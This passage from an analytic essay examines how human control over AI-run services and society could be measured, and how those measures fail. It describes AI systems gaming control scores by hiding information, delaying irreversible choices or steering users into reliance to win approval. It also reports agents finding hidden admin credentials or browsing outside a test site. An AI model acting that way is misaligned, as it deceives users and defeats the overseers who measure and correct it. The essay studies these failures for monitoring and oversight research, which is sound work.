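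Directed information has the same weakness because it counts both goal revelation and influence that the goal does not explain. If the official's goal is to decide each case correctly, goal revelation falls from 0.469 bits with the files to 0 without them, while the unexplained influence rises from 0 to 1 bit. Rewarding only goal revelation removes the gain from noise, but it requires knowing what she was trying to do in each case.

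The AI could still raise goal revelation by sending the official a more even mix of cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prevent this by fixing the assumed distribution of goals in advance, independently of what the AI does. If that distribution gives approval and refusal equal weight, an official who reads the files scores 1 bit whatever cases she receives, so the score reflects the assumed mix of cases, not the real one.

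Ordinary empowerment from the switch to the outcome is 1 bit with or without the files. The system gains nothing by hiding them, but an assessor who relies on this measure would not notice that they were missing.

### Hoarding options

Suppose a patient can order an irreversible operation. Each morning, an AI system scores her empowerment by her control over whether she will have had the operation a week later. The score is 1 bit before the operation and 0 afterwards. If the system arranges the operation on the first day, the daily scores add up to 1. If it asks her to confirm the order on seven consecutive days, they add up to 7, because she can still decide against the operation until the last confirmation. A system that maximizes the total therefore has an incentive to delay the operation, and likewise to delay marriage, the sale of a house or any other choice that rules out alternatives.

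The score is highest if the operation stays available and the patient never orders it. A system that could talk her into waiting would therefore score even higher than one that kept asking for confirmation. Refusing outright would not work, because a patient whose orders never take effect has an empowerment of 0.

Individual power creates a similar incentive to delay a patient's operation, since the operation puts one of her two possible goals permanently out of reach. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that delaying an irreversible order leaves a person with the power to decide for longer. They expect their robot to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could not have attained the goal. The discount for delay also discourages waiting, but the designer chooses its size, and a patient whose condition is getting worse may need the robot to act sooner than it would under the formula.

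One repair is to define goals over whole courses of events instead of single states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. A patient's goal can then be to have an operation before Friday, and a couple's goal can be to stay married for ten years. Obstruction makes these goals less attainable, so it lowers the score. However, the designer has to think of such goals in advance, and a list with few such goals would still favour waiting.

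A simpler fix is to ignore the loss of any options the person chooses to give up. This removes the system's reason to obstruct her, but the system would then not be penalized for persuading her to give them up.

### Effects that do not last

Suppose the service follows the switch today but replaces the official's decision with its own ten days later. Empowerment is 1 bit when measured after one week and zero when measured after two. If the system's reward depends only on the state after a week, training gives it no reason to preserve the official's decisions any longer. Closed-loop empowerment has the same problem if its horizon is long enough to include the decision, because it measures influence on the whole sequence of states and so counts an effect in full even if it later disappears.

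The assessor could pick the day of the check at random, so that the system cannot time the reversal. If the check has a 10 per cent chance of happening each day, it falls within the first ten days 65 per cent of the time. A decision that lasts ten days then scores 0.65 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a permanent one. With a daily chance of 1 per cent, the temporary decision scores 0.10 bits.

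The second scheme separates the two cases well, but the assessor waits 100 days on average for each result. In that time, other events can change the outcome and make even lasting influence look weak. Some reversals are legitimate, as when an applicant wins an appeal or voters elect a new government. The assessor therefore has to find out whether a decision lasted and, if it didn't, who reversed it.

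### Choosing flattering definitions

An institution can raise its score by changing what it counts, without any optimisation. Suppose an official decides 100 applications, of which ten deserve refusal, and produces 46.9 bits in total. An AI system then takes over 80 of the approvals and sends her the other 20 cases, including all ten refusals. Her score per decision rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, while her total falls to 20 bits. This could be a sensible division of labour, but her score per decision would rise just as much if the system decided its 80 cases badly.

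The choice of which people to include matters as much. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the power of a group gives extra weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1, a group in which one person has 2 bits and another has none scores −0.32. If the analyst leaves out the second person, the score rises to 2. The formula therefore creates the strongest incentive to leave out the people with the least power, whom it was designed to protect. An office might exclude such people by counting only its registered users, which omits applicants who have given up. In the grid experiments, the assistant's objective likewise left out the bystanders who lost empowerment.

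A padded list of goals can also produce an impossible score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lower bound on goal revelation, which they designed for use with interaction logs, compares two rates. The first, p, is how often events satisfy the goal the person was pursuing. The second, q, is how often they satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. The bound is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

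If the service follows the switch nine times in ten and the goals are approval and refusal, then p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and the bound is 0.53 bits. If the office then adds six goals that nobody pursues and no event satisfies, q falls to 1/8 and the formula gives 2.25 bits, although a choice between two decisions can reveal at most 1 bit. The bound holds only if all the listed goals are equally likely. They no longer are, but a reader could not tell this from the final figure alone.

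An AI system could exploit the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of goals, and they have announced a companion paper on this failure and a repair to the system's architecture. An institution can reduce the problem by having an outsider set the outcomes, people and goals before anyone takes a measurement. However, a fixed list goes out of date, and if it is published, the operator can see which losses nobody will count.

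### Steering the person who chooses

Suppose the service obeys the switch every day and the files are complete. The official is free to ignore the AI system's advice, but she has come to follow it every time. Her capacity is 1 bit a day, and her effective empowerment is also 1 bit if the system recommends approval and refusal equally often. If she has adopted the system's aims as her own, she gets what she wants every day, so measures based on her goals are also at their maximum. Yet the system determines every decision. All these measures take the person's actions or goals as given, so they don't measure what influenced them.

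As with the shared news, conditioning on the advice does not help, because the directed information falls to 0 whether the system steers her or only predicts what she was going to decide anyway.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how a person comes to rely on advice. An AI system that can only talk seems safe, because nothing happens until somebody acts on what it says. Oberman calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice the influence coefficient, ε. In each round she does as the system advises with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The coefficient changes from one round to the next:

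ε(next) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the current message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as less independent behaviour remains. If η is 0.1 and reliance does not fade, ε goes from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27. If δ is instead 0.05, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later she can no longer reconstruct the route alone.

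He defines a person's power as the value she can guarantee. For any goal, she chooses the best plan for the times when she does not defer, and the system then sends whatever messages are worst for her. In his smallest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If the system recommends the easy one, she can guarantee a value of 1 − ε per round.

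Oberman proves that more influence never increases this guarantee, provided that the system can recommend anything the person could have done herself. This holds even if the system always recommends what she would have chosen. She then gets the full value in every round, but she could not secure it if the advice changed.

He rejects empowerment as a measure of this loss because it is not connected to anything the person values. The number of bits also depends on where the channel begins. If it begins at the switch, the official has 1 bit. Suppose instead that it begins with the decision she would have made without advice, ε is 0.5, and the system always recommends approval. Her own judgement then decides the outcome half the time, and the system's recommendation decides it the other half. This is the same channel as in the office with forced approvals, so its capacity is again 0.32 bits.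 Starting the channel at her unaided judgement would therefore reveal the steering, but nobody can record that judgement once she has stopped forming it.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman's adviser earns reward from the user's approval. In each round it gives either the most helpful answer or a "cultivating" message, which is more flattering or builds more dependence but earns c less approval. Users who already rely on the system question it less, so approval also includes a bonus of αε. A cultivating message therefore costs c now and adds up to αη to the approval in each later round. In a relationship with no end date, it pays if the adviser's discount factor γ exceeds

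γ* = c / [αη + c(1 − δ)].

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold is 0.1/0.11 = 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is above it, so it will cultivate if it has enough rounds for the discounted gain in approval to exceed c. Suppose the system's memory is wiped after each session, which returns ε to 0. In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating first message raises approval by 0.01 in each of the fourteen later rounds. After discounting, these gains total 0.097, which is less than c. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, so the optimal adviser cultivates in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones.

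That one extra round does little harm. In a sixteen-round session, the adviser gains from cultivating only once, and ε reaches just 1 per cent. If nobody wipes the memory, the same adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and stops with ε at 47 per cent. With γ = 0.99, it stops with ε at about 90 per cent. A system could therefore pass a safety test made up of short conversations and still build strong reliance over a year.

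### Which safeguards limit the loss

The table compares three safeguards in Oberman's model.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A check at launch that people do not yet rely on the system | Influence at launch only | Reliance can grow afterwards, even if every message passes the check |
| A fixed cap on ε that the conversation cannot change | The value the person can no longer guarantee from her present situation | The incentive to build reliance up to the cap; harm already done |
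| A memory wipe after sufficiently short sessions | The incentive to build reliance | Influence that builds up within a session anyway; harm already done |

The launch check fails because it limits each message's effect to the current ε, which no message can exceed. Every message therefore passes while ε rises.

A cap of ε guarantees that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², but this bound is weak over long periods. The largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5 per cent, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the cap must be below 1 per cent for the bound to rule out a total loss. These figures are for the worst case. In the two-task example, a 5 per cent cap limits the loss to 5 per cent of the value in each round.

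Neither a cap nor a memory wipe reverses harm that has already happened. Suppose the system gives a person the same advice in every round, and following it even once puts her in a permanently bad situation. Even with a cap of 5 per cent, the chance that she has followed it within 100 rounds is over 99 per cent. A cap also limits good advice as much as bad, and a memory wipe removes continuity that users may value. Oberman adds that the people who set and enforce a cap may themselves rely on AI advice.

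The model leaves out several ways advice changes people. It holds a person's goals fixed, so it does not cover an official who adopts the system's goals. It also assumes that her skills do not decline with disuse. In the model, she either follows the advice or ignores it, whereas a real driver might infer traffic ahead from a suggested detour and choose a third route. The model also uses a single number for her trust in advice on every subject. Oberman chose the values in his examples to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from data.

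The threshold γ* depends on the assumption that cultivating messages earn less approval at first. If they lose no approval, γ* is 0, and even a very short-sighted adviser has a reason to send them.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team counted an interaction as disempowering if it led a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not her own or act against her values. Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's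 ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

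The cases closest to Oberman's model are those in which users let Claude decide what they would do. They asked what to say to a partner or an employer, accepted a complete script and came back for the next step. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

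User ratings bear on Oberman's assumption about approval. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, but those in which users had already acted against their values got a lower share. If reliance-building messages are popular from the start, the cost c is zero or negative, and an adviser needs no patience to prefer them. The ratings do not establish that these messages are popular from the start, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and we don't know how the same user would have rated a different reply. People looking for agreement may also give more generous ratings.

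Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which scores candidate replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users chose to leave ratings.

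None of these figures is an estimate of ε. The study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone's reliance grew, and it covers only one company's product. Its definition also differs from Oberman's. Sharma and colleagues do not count a user as disempowered if she willingly follows good advice that matches her values, but in Oberman's model she has lost some of what she could guarantee for herself.

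### Monitoring and training

Developers can use a score of human control to monitor a system trained for some other purpose, or as a reward in training. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the bound they compute from interaction logs only for monitoring. They write that "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement", and they do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

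A high score is evidence of control only if high scores usually come from control. Suppose one in a hundred versions of the AI system in the benefits office contains a trick, such as hiding the files, that gives it a higher score than any honest version. If the office chooses a version without regard to its score and then measures it, the chance of being misled is 1 per cent. If it measures ten versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is about 10 per cent. With a hundred versions it is 63 per cent, and with a thousand it is almost 100 per cent. Training can compare far more than a thousand versions.

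A score used only for monitoring can also be corrupted, though more slowly, because an office that replaces its system whenever the score is low is selecting for high scores. Monitoring also misses whatever the measure leaves out. Training for user approval could produce a system that steers the official even if nobody rewarded it for the control score, and a monitor that measured the capacity of her switch would still show 1 bit.

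Every proxy can be gamed, including the approval ratings that developers already use, so a flawed measure of control could still improve on approval alone. Some of these failures require an optimiser strong enough to find them, but others do not. An institution can choose flattering definitions without any optimiser, and a system can cause delay just by asking for another confirmation. The Lunar Lander copilot that overrode its player was also a simple system.

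The second point fits long-term steering better. In Oberman's model, when building reliance means giving up approval, an adviser does it only if it is patient enough. Selecting the best of 32 replies with a standard preference model also did not make disempowering replies much more common. But this protection exists because current optimisation is weak or short-term, so developers would have to test for it again whenever they trained a system more intensively or gave it a longer memory.

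Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation offers some protection against small errors in a measure, but little against large ones. The toggle board scores 5.3 bits more empowerment than the open rooms, so a robot that softly maximised empowerment with β = 2 would choose the board about 1,550 times as often as the rooms.

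## Estimating humanity's remaining influence over AI-run systems

To measure people's influence over an AI-run system, an analyst has to decide which people count as the agent, which acts count as inputs, which results count as outputs, how long to wait for an effect, and what to compare the measurement with. In the switch example, all of these choices are given. In a working benefits office, the analyst has to make them, and each can change the result.

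Suppose the company that built the office's AI system can change any decision by updating the software, while the officials' switches do nothing. Empowerment is then 0 if the agent is defined as the officials, but at its maximum if the agent is defined as humanity as a whole, which includes the company's engineers. A single score for humanity can therefore stay high while almost everyone loses influence to a few people.

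If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, then the inputs include refusing to work as well as votes and instructions. Refusing has an effect only if the institution cannot replace the workers. Strikes are rare, so a list of inputs based on everyday behaviour would omit this influence. The choice of outputs is also open, since an official may control every individual decision but not the eligibility rules, or the reverse.

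The measurement period matters because some losses of influence are reversible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. A one-year measurement cannot establish permanence, though it could test whether people can still undo the previous year's changes.

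An official's measured gain or loss of influence depends on the baseline. Suppose human clerks used to carry out her instructions with a random error one day in ten, and the AI system that replaced them errs one day in a hundred. Her capacity has risen from 0.53 bits a day to 0.92. That is 0.08 bits short of perfect obedience but 0.39 more than she had with the clerks, so an assessor who reported only the shortfall would wrongly suggest that she had lost influence.

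Sienicki and Sienicki compare the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of society's capacity to control them, and acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. Subtracting one from the other would require fixed definitions and common units. They add that a widening gap would not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient.

### Counting AI use

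Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that do not require defining a channel or calculating its capacity. The table lists the main ones and gives a reason why a change in each could be misleading.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Why a change is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI | People may own the AI systems and direct what they do |
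| Culture | The proportion of popular content that people mainly create; the number and depth of relationships between people and AI; AI's ability to persuade and to move people emotionally | People may choose and shape what AI produces |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policy and security; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Laws can grow more complex for other reasons, and AI can help people understand them |

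Labour's share of GDP is the easiest of these to track. In the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would be good evidence that the economy needed less human work. It would be weaker evidence that people had lost influence, because they might keep it through ownership, taxes or votes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems lack an outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

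Measures of AI use do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer who has AI write every line may determine more about the finished program than she could have done alone, while an official who signs an AI system's drafts unread has no influence over what they say. Both would raise an index of AI use. Suppose AI decides 95 per cent of cases in one office, under rules that officials set and can change at any time. In another office it decides half the cases, and nobody can change how. Ranking the offices by AI use can wrongly suggest that people have less influence in the first. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell augmentation from displacement among their open research questions.

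Asking people directly about their influence helps only partly. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits in 2025. Participants most commonly reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, for example by finishing tasks faster or thinking more clearly. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, and those who reported personal gains rarely also felt they had power over society. One participant said she felt powerless over what AI would do to society.

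These reports show how people feel, and a chatbot's failures do not change them much. One business owner's chatbot promised her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much overall. Beacock and colleagues caution that people who feel greater agency may not see material effects or gain lasting ability. They also recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so the sample leaves out anyone who had tried them and stopped.

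### Why individual scores do not add up

If an assessor could measure each person's influence, adding up the results would still not give humanity's influence. Suppose about a million people vote for one of two candidates, each by tossing a fair coin. One vote decides the election only if the others split evenly. With n voters, the probability of this is about

p = √(2/(πn)),

which is 0.0008 for a million voters. Knowing how one person voted therefore improves an onlooker's chance of naming the winner from 50 per cent to 50.04 per cent. In bits, the vote is worth about p²/(2 ln 2), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

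A million such votes add up to 0.46 bits, and the sum is the same for any large electorate because the number of voters cancels out. But the ballots together determine the winner completely, so the electorate as a whole has 1 bit of influence. The other 0.54 bits come from combinations of votes and cannot be attributed to any single voter, much as the bit in the secret-key office came from the setting and the key together.

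The gap can be much larger. If each voter chose the first candidate with 51 per cent probability, the chance of an even split among a million others would be about 10⁻⁹⁰. Every individual score and their sum would be practically zero, even though the electorate could still elect either candidate if enough people changed their minds.

The sum can also rise when it should fall. If officials threw away every ballot except one, that voter would have 1 bit and everyone else would have none. The sum would rise from 0.46 to 1 because one person decided the election. In other cases the sum is too high. Suppose any member of a ten-person committee can reverse its decision, and we score each member as if she knew the others' choices. Each member then has 1 bit, for a total of 10, although the committee makes only one two-way decision.

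An assessor must therefore calculate collective influence by treating everyone's acts as one joint input, and then report separately how that influence is distributed. Treating the acts as joint means assuming that people can coordinate. Voters who cannot communicate, or who each hear a different account of what the candidates stand for, may together have the full bit of capacity but be unable to use it in practice.

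A small group that votes together can have a large effect when everyone else is evenly divided. In an electorate of one million, if one voter in a thousand follows the same AI adviser and the rest vote at random, the adviser's candidate wins about 84 per cent of the time. The adviser then has 0.37 bits of influence, around 800,000 times as much as one independent voter. Real voters do not choose at random, and in a lopsided election such a small group would not change the result.

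### Limits set by ballots and by human speed

In one election, an electorate that chooses among k candidates can convey at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates and 3 bits for eight. If two parties instead divide 100 seats, there are 101 possible results and the limit is 6.66 bits, though many of those results differ by only a seat or two. These limits apply only to influence over the election result. If the winners cannot change what AI-run departments do, the electorate has no influence over those departments, however many candidates stood.

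Human speed also limits how much influence people can have. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveyed tasks from typing to memory. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the survey found that people typically produce about 10 bits per second of information that affects the outcome of the task. For a typist, this rate is the number of characters per second multiplied by the entropy per character. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

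Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the rate depends on the task. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits a second for a mouse and less than half a bit for the brain-computer interface. The claim is also controversial. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* contrasts the 10 bits with roughly a billion bits a second of sensory input, and notes that Zheng and Meister expected their conclusion to upset many people.

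If a person's actions carry about 10 bits of information per second, that rate limits how closely one person can supervise a fast system. The directed information from an official's actions to the system's decisions cannot exceed the entropy of her actions. If the system decides 1,000 applications a second, she can contribute at most about 0.01 bits per decision on average. Hiring more officials raises the limit in proportion, as long as they act independently.

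Even under this ceiling, a single bit can have a large effect. An instruction to suspend all payments may take 1 bit and affect every applicant. The ballot constrains voters more than human speed does. In four years of sixteen-hour days, a person could produce about 840 million bits at this rate, while a ballot with two candidates records only one. Multiplying 10 bits a second by the world's population would give a very large number, but most of those bits go into typing, talking and moving about, and the total does not measure how AI-run institutions respond.

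### What records of past decisions show

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give a measure that an office could calculate from its logs. Let Z be the action finally taken and Y everything the automation contributed, such as its analysis and recommendation. The human share is

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the automation did. It is 0 if the automation determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

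Suppose the AI system recommends approval in half of all cases, and the official departs from its recommendation in one case in ten, in no pattern that the system's data could predict. Her share is 47 per cent. If she departs from it in one case in fifty, her share is 14 per cent. Her share is the same whether her departures correct the system's errors or add new ones. The calculation also attributes everything the automation leaves unexplained to the human. If the software made random choices that the log left out, they would count towards the official's share.

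Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The human operator sees the classification, has some independent evidence, and always makes the final decision. Sensitivity is how well the operator or the system can tell targets from other objects. The table shows the operator's share when she and the system's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is.

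| Machine's sensitivity relative to the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator's share is larger when she and the machine weigh errors differently. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is normally under 10 per cent. It rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, because she then has reason to distrust its recommendations. In the model, her share is the same whether she must authorise each attack or can only stop it, because the flow of information is the same.

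Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has a meaningful effect. Their calculation supports this even though it favours the operator by assuming that she is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is. They left comparisons with real operators to later work. The operator in the model could still overrule the machine every time, so her capacity is 1 bit even when her share is close to zero. A low share is therefore good evidence that she adds little at present, but poor evidence that she could not intervene.

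The influence of AI systems is easier to study because researchers can run the same system many times. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the effective empowerment of language models that act over several steps, such as browsing a website. Text makes this difficult because simple counting treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, although they describe the same one. The method therefore converts text into numerical representations in which similar descriptions lie close together, then uses a contrastive method to estimate how much each action affects what follows.

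In two text games where the true values could be calculated, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.94. In a grid game, agents had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment when they reasoned step by step before acting and 0.01 bits when they didn't. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, they had 0.29 bits with this reasoning and 0.09 bits without it. Agents with higher scores also tended to earn more reward.

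The results on more realistic tasks were mixed. Empowerment tracked success closely in three of four website domains but not in the fourth. One model had a high empowerment score on a forum task despite performing badly, because 40 per cent of its runs left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a retail customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment scores than larger ones because they made up invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as influence.

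On a modified shopping site, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use the administrator's controls. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to the approximation they used. A monitor based on these scores could flag the moment when an AI system gains control over more of its surroundings, without needing a list of dangerous actions.

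However, a capable assistant that follows orders can raise its own empowerment and its user's at the same time, so an AI system's score does not determine how much influence people have left. To measure the user's influence, an analyst would have to treat the user's messages as the actions and record what happened afterwards. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure leaves out indirect influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is how an AI adviser would affect an official.

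Both methods depend on repetition. Song and colleagues used 800 or 1,600 runs of each game, whereas a country with an election every four years holds 25 in a century. Suppose an analyst codes each election and the policy that followed as one of two values, and includes one previous election as history. Tsur and colleagues' formula for estimates that arise by chance then implies an average of 0.17 bits even if elections have no influence. A result would have to exceed 0.36 bits to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The formula is for long records, so these figures are rough with only 25 elections.

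Estimates can also mislead when influence changes during the period measured. If a service follows the switch for half a year and its outcomes are then decided by coin toss for the other half, the outcomes match the settings on about 75 per cent of days. An estimate for the whole year gives 0.19 bits a day, although the true figure was 1 bit in the first half and 0 in the second. Separate monthly estimates would reveal such an abrupt fall. Measuring a slow decline requires periods long enough to give a reliable estimate but short enough that influence hardly changes within them, and for a society there may be no such periods. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time and checking whether it converges. That works for a system that eventually stabilises, but gradual disempowerment would keep changing the system.

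### Randomised tests of human levers

An auditor who can intervene needs fewer assumptions, because random assignment removes hidden common causes. The simplest test in the benefits office takes a set of cases, sets the switch by tossing a coin, and compares the approval rates for the two settings. If d is the difference between the rates, the number of cases required is about

N = 7.85 / d².

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, assuming that the cases are independent and the overall approval rate is about one half.

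| Approval rate with the switch at 1 and at 0 | Influence (bits per decision) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.19 | About 30 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.029 | About 200 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.0072 | About 780 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.00029 | About 19,600 |

The number of cases needed to detect a small influence is about 5.7 divided by the influence in bits. Detecting the influence of one voter among a million coin-tossers would take about 12 million elections. Substantial influence over a busy service is much easier to detect. An auditor would need about 100 tests in each of two consecutive years to find out whether the service's rate of following the switch had fallen from 90 per cent to 75 per cent.

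A coin flip would decide some people's applications. An auditor could limit the test to cases where the law allows either decision, or send in fictitious applications. Fictitious applications harm nobody, but they show how the service treats real ones only if the system cannot recognise them.

For appeals, an auditor can randomise an invitation instead of the decision. Suppose the office refuses 1,100 applicants and sends half of them a letter offering help with an appeal. Of those invited, 30 per cent appeal and 8 per cent eventually get their benefit. Of the others, 10 per cent appeal and 4 per cent get it. The letter produced 20 extra appeals and 4 extra approvals per hundred people invited, so an appeal that happened because of the letter succeeded about one time in five. This assumes that the letter affected decisions only by causing appeals. An auditor would need about 1,100 applicants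 to detect the difference in approval rates reliably.

In this example, the invitation accounts for only about 0.005 bits per applicant, even though it changed the result for 22 families. An auditor would do better to report the success rate alongside the bits.

If officials change an eligibility rule for the whole office and 10,000 decisions follow, the auditor has tested the rule once rather than 10,000 times. To test whether office-wide instructions still work, the auditor would have to vary them across many branches or many weeks, and a company that runs every branch on one AI system may not be able to separate the branches.

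Emergency controls are even harder to assess, because nobody wants to use them often. An office can hold drills in which staff shut the system down and process applications by hand. After ten successful drills in a row, a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent would be consistent with the results at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The office would need about 60 successful drills in a row to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent. A system might also shut down in a drill that causes little disruption, but be impossible to switch off on a day when thousands of people depend on it.

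Researchers can't randomly assign a country's election results, but very close elections are a partial substitute because chance largely decides who wins. If AI-run departments behaved the same way whichever side had narrowly won, that would be evidence that the vote no longer affected them. There are too few national elections for this test, but a country with thousands of municipalities might have enough close local elections to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in what the departments do.

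### Logs of what people were trying to do

Randomised tests show whether a lever works, but not whether anyone wants its effect. Where a service records what users are trying to achieve, an analyst can use the lower bound on goal revelation, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the satisfaction floor. This is the bound that a padded list of goals inflated earlier. The analyst divides the log into windows, each with one pursued goal. In the formula, p is the fraction of windows in which events satisfied the pursued goal. The other rate, q, is K/N, where N is the number of goals on the list and K is the average number that events satisfied in a window, whether or not anybody was pursuing them.

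The bound comes from a test in which an onlooker receives a record of events and a goal, and checks only whether the events satisfied the goal. The answer is yes with probability p when the goal is the one the person was pursuing, and with probability K/N when the goals have been shuffled among the records. The further apart these probabilities are, the more the events must depend on people's goals. The result is a lower bound because a yes-or-no check cannot reveal more of this dependence than the full record does.

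Suppose a service has 100 equally likely goals, which makes the maximum log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

| Pursued goals satisfied | Goals satisfied per window, of 100 | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 1.65 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 30 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 30 | 0.51 |

In the third row, people succeed as often as in the first, but the floor is much lower because the outcome depends less on them. Events satisfy 30 goals in every window, so a person would have a 30 per cent chance of success whatever she pursued. A service that gives everyone the same generous package could produce such a record, and its users may be content even though they have little influence over what they get.

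The last row shows why the floor can mislead when read on its own. This service satisfies 30 goals in every window but always avoids the one the person wants. Its floor is higher than the third service's because events depend more on her goal, even though that dependence works against her. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out the need to check whether p is above or below K/N. An office that published the floor should therefore publish both rates with it.

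These averages become precise fairly quickly, unlike the estimates for histories of elections. With 1,000 independent windows and a success rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If K is known exactly, the floor lies between about 1.51 and 1.80 bits. This floor also holds when the goals overlap, unlike the earlier one based on individual power.

The main difficulty is recording the goals. Users of a benefits office or booking service can state what they want on a form before the service responds. If an analyst instead infers the goal afterwards from what the user accepted, the user will almost always appear to have succeeded. The same problem arises if the AI system suggests a goal and then fulfils it. If most people pursue the same few goals, an analyst can calculate both averages separately for each goal and then weight the goals equally, provided the log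 contains enough examples of the rare ones.

### From one service to a whole society

An auditor could start collecting several of these figures now for a single service. The table lists what each figure requires and what prevents the same calculation for a society.

| Quantity | What one service needs | Obstacle for a whole society |
|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer's human share | Logs of recommendations and final actions, with stable software | No common record of decisions, and constant change |
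| Influence of one lever, such as an override or appeal | A few dozen to a few thousand randomised cases | Most national levers cannot be randomised |
| Satisfaction floor | Goals stated in advance, and a record of whether events satisfied them | No agreed list of goals |
| Empowerment over a year of decisions | A reliable simulation of the service and everyone who responds to it | No such simulation of a society |

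There is no credible estimate of humanity's empowerment over an economy, a culture or a state. Credible numbers exist for some of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as labour's share of income, and we can calculate upper limits on empowerment, such as 1 bit for an election with two candidates, but neither measures how much influence people have. An estimate in bits would mean little until someone defined the outcomes it covered.

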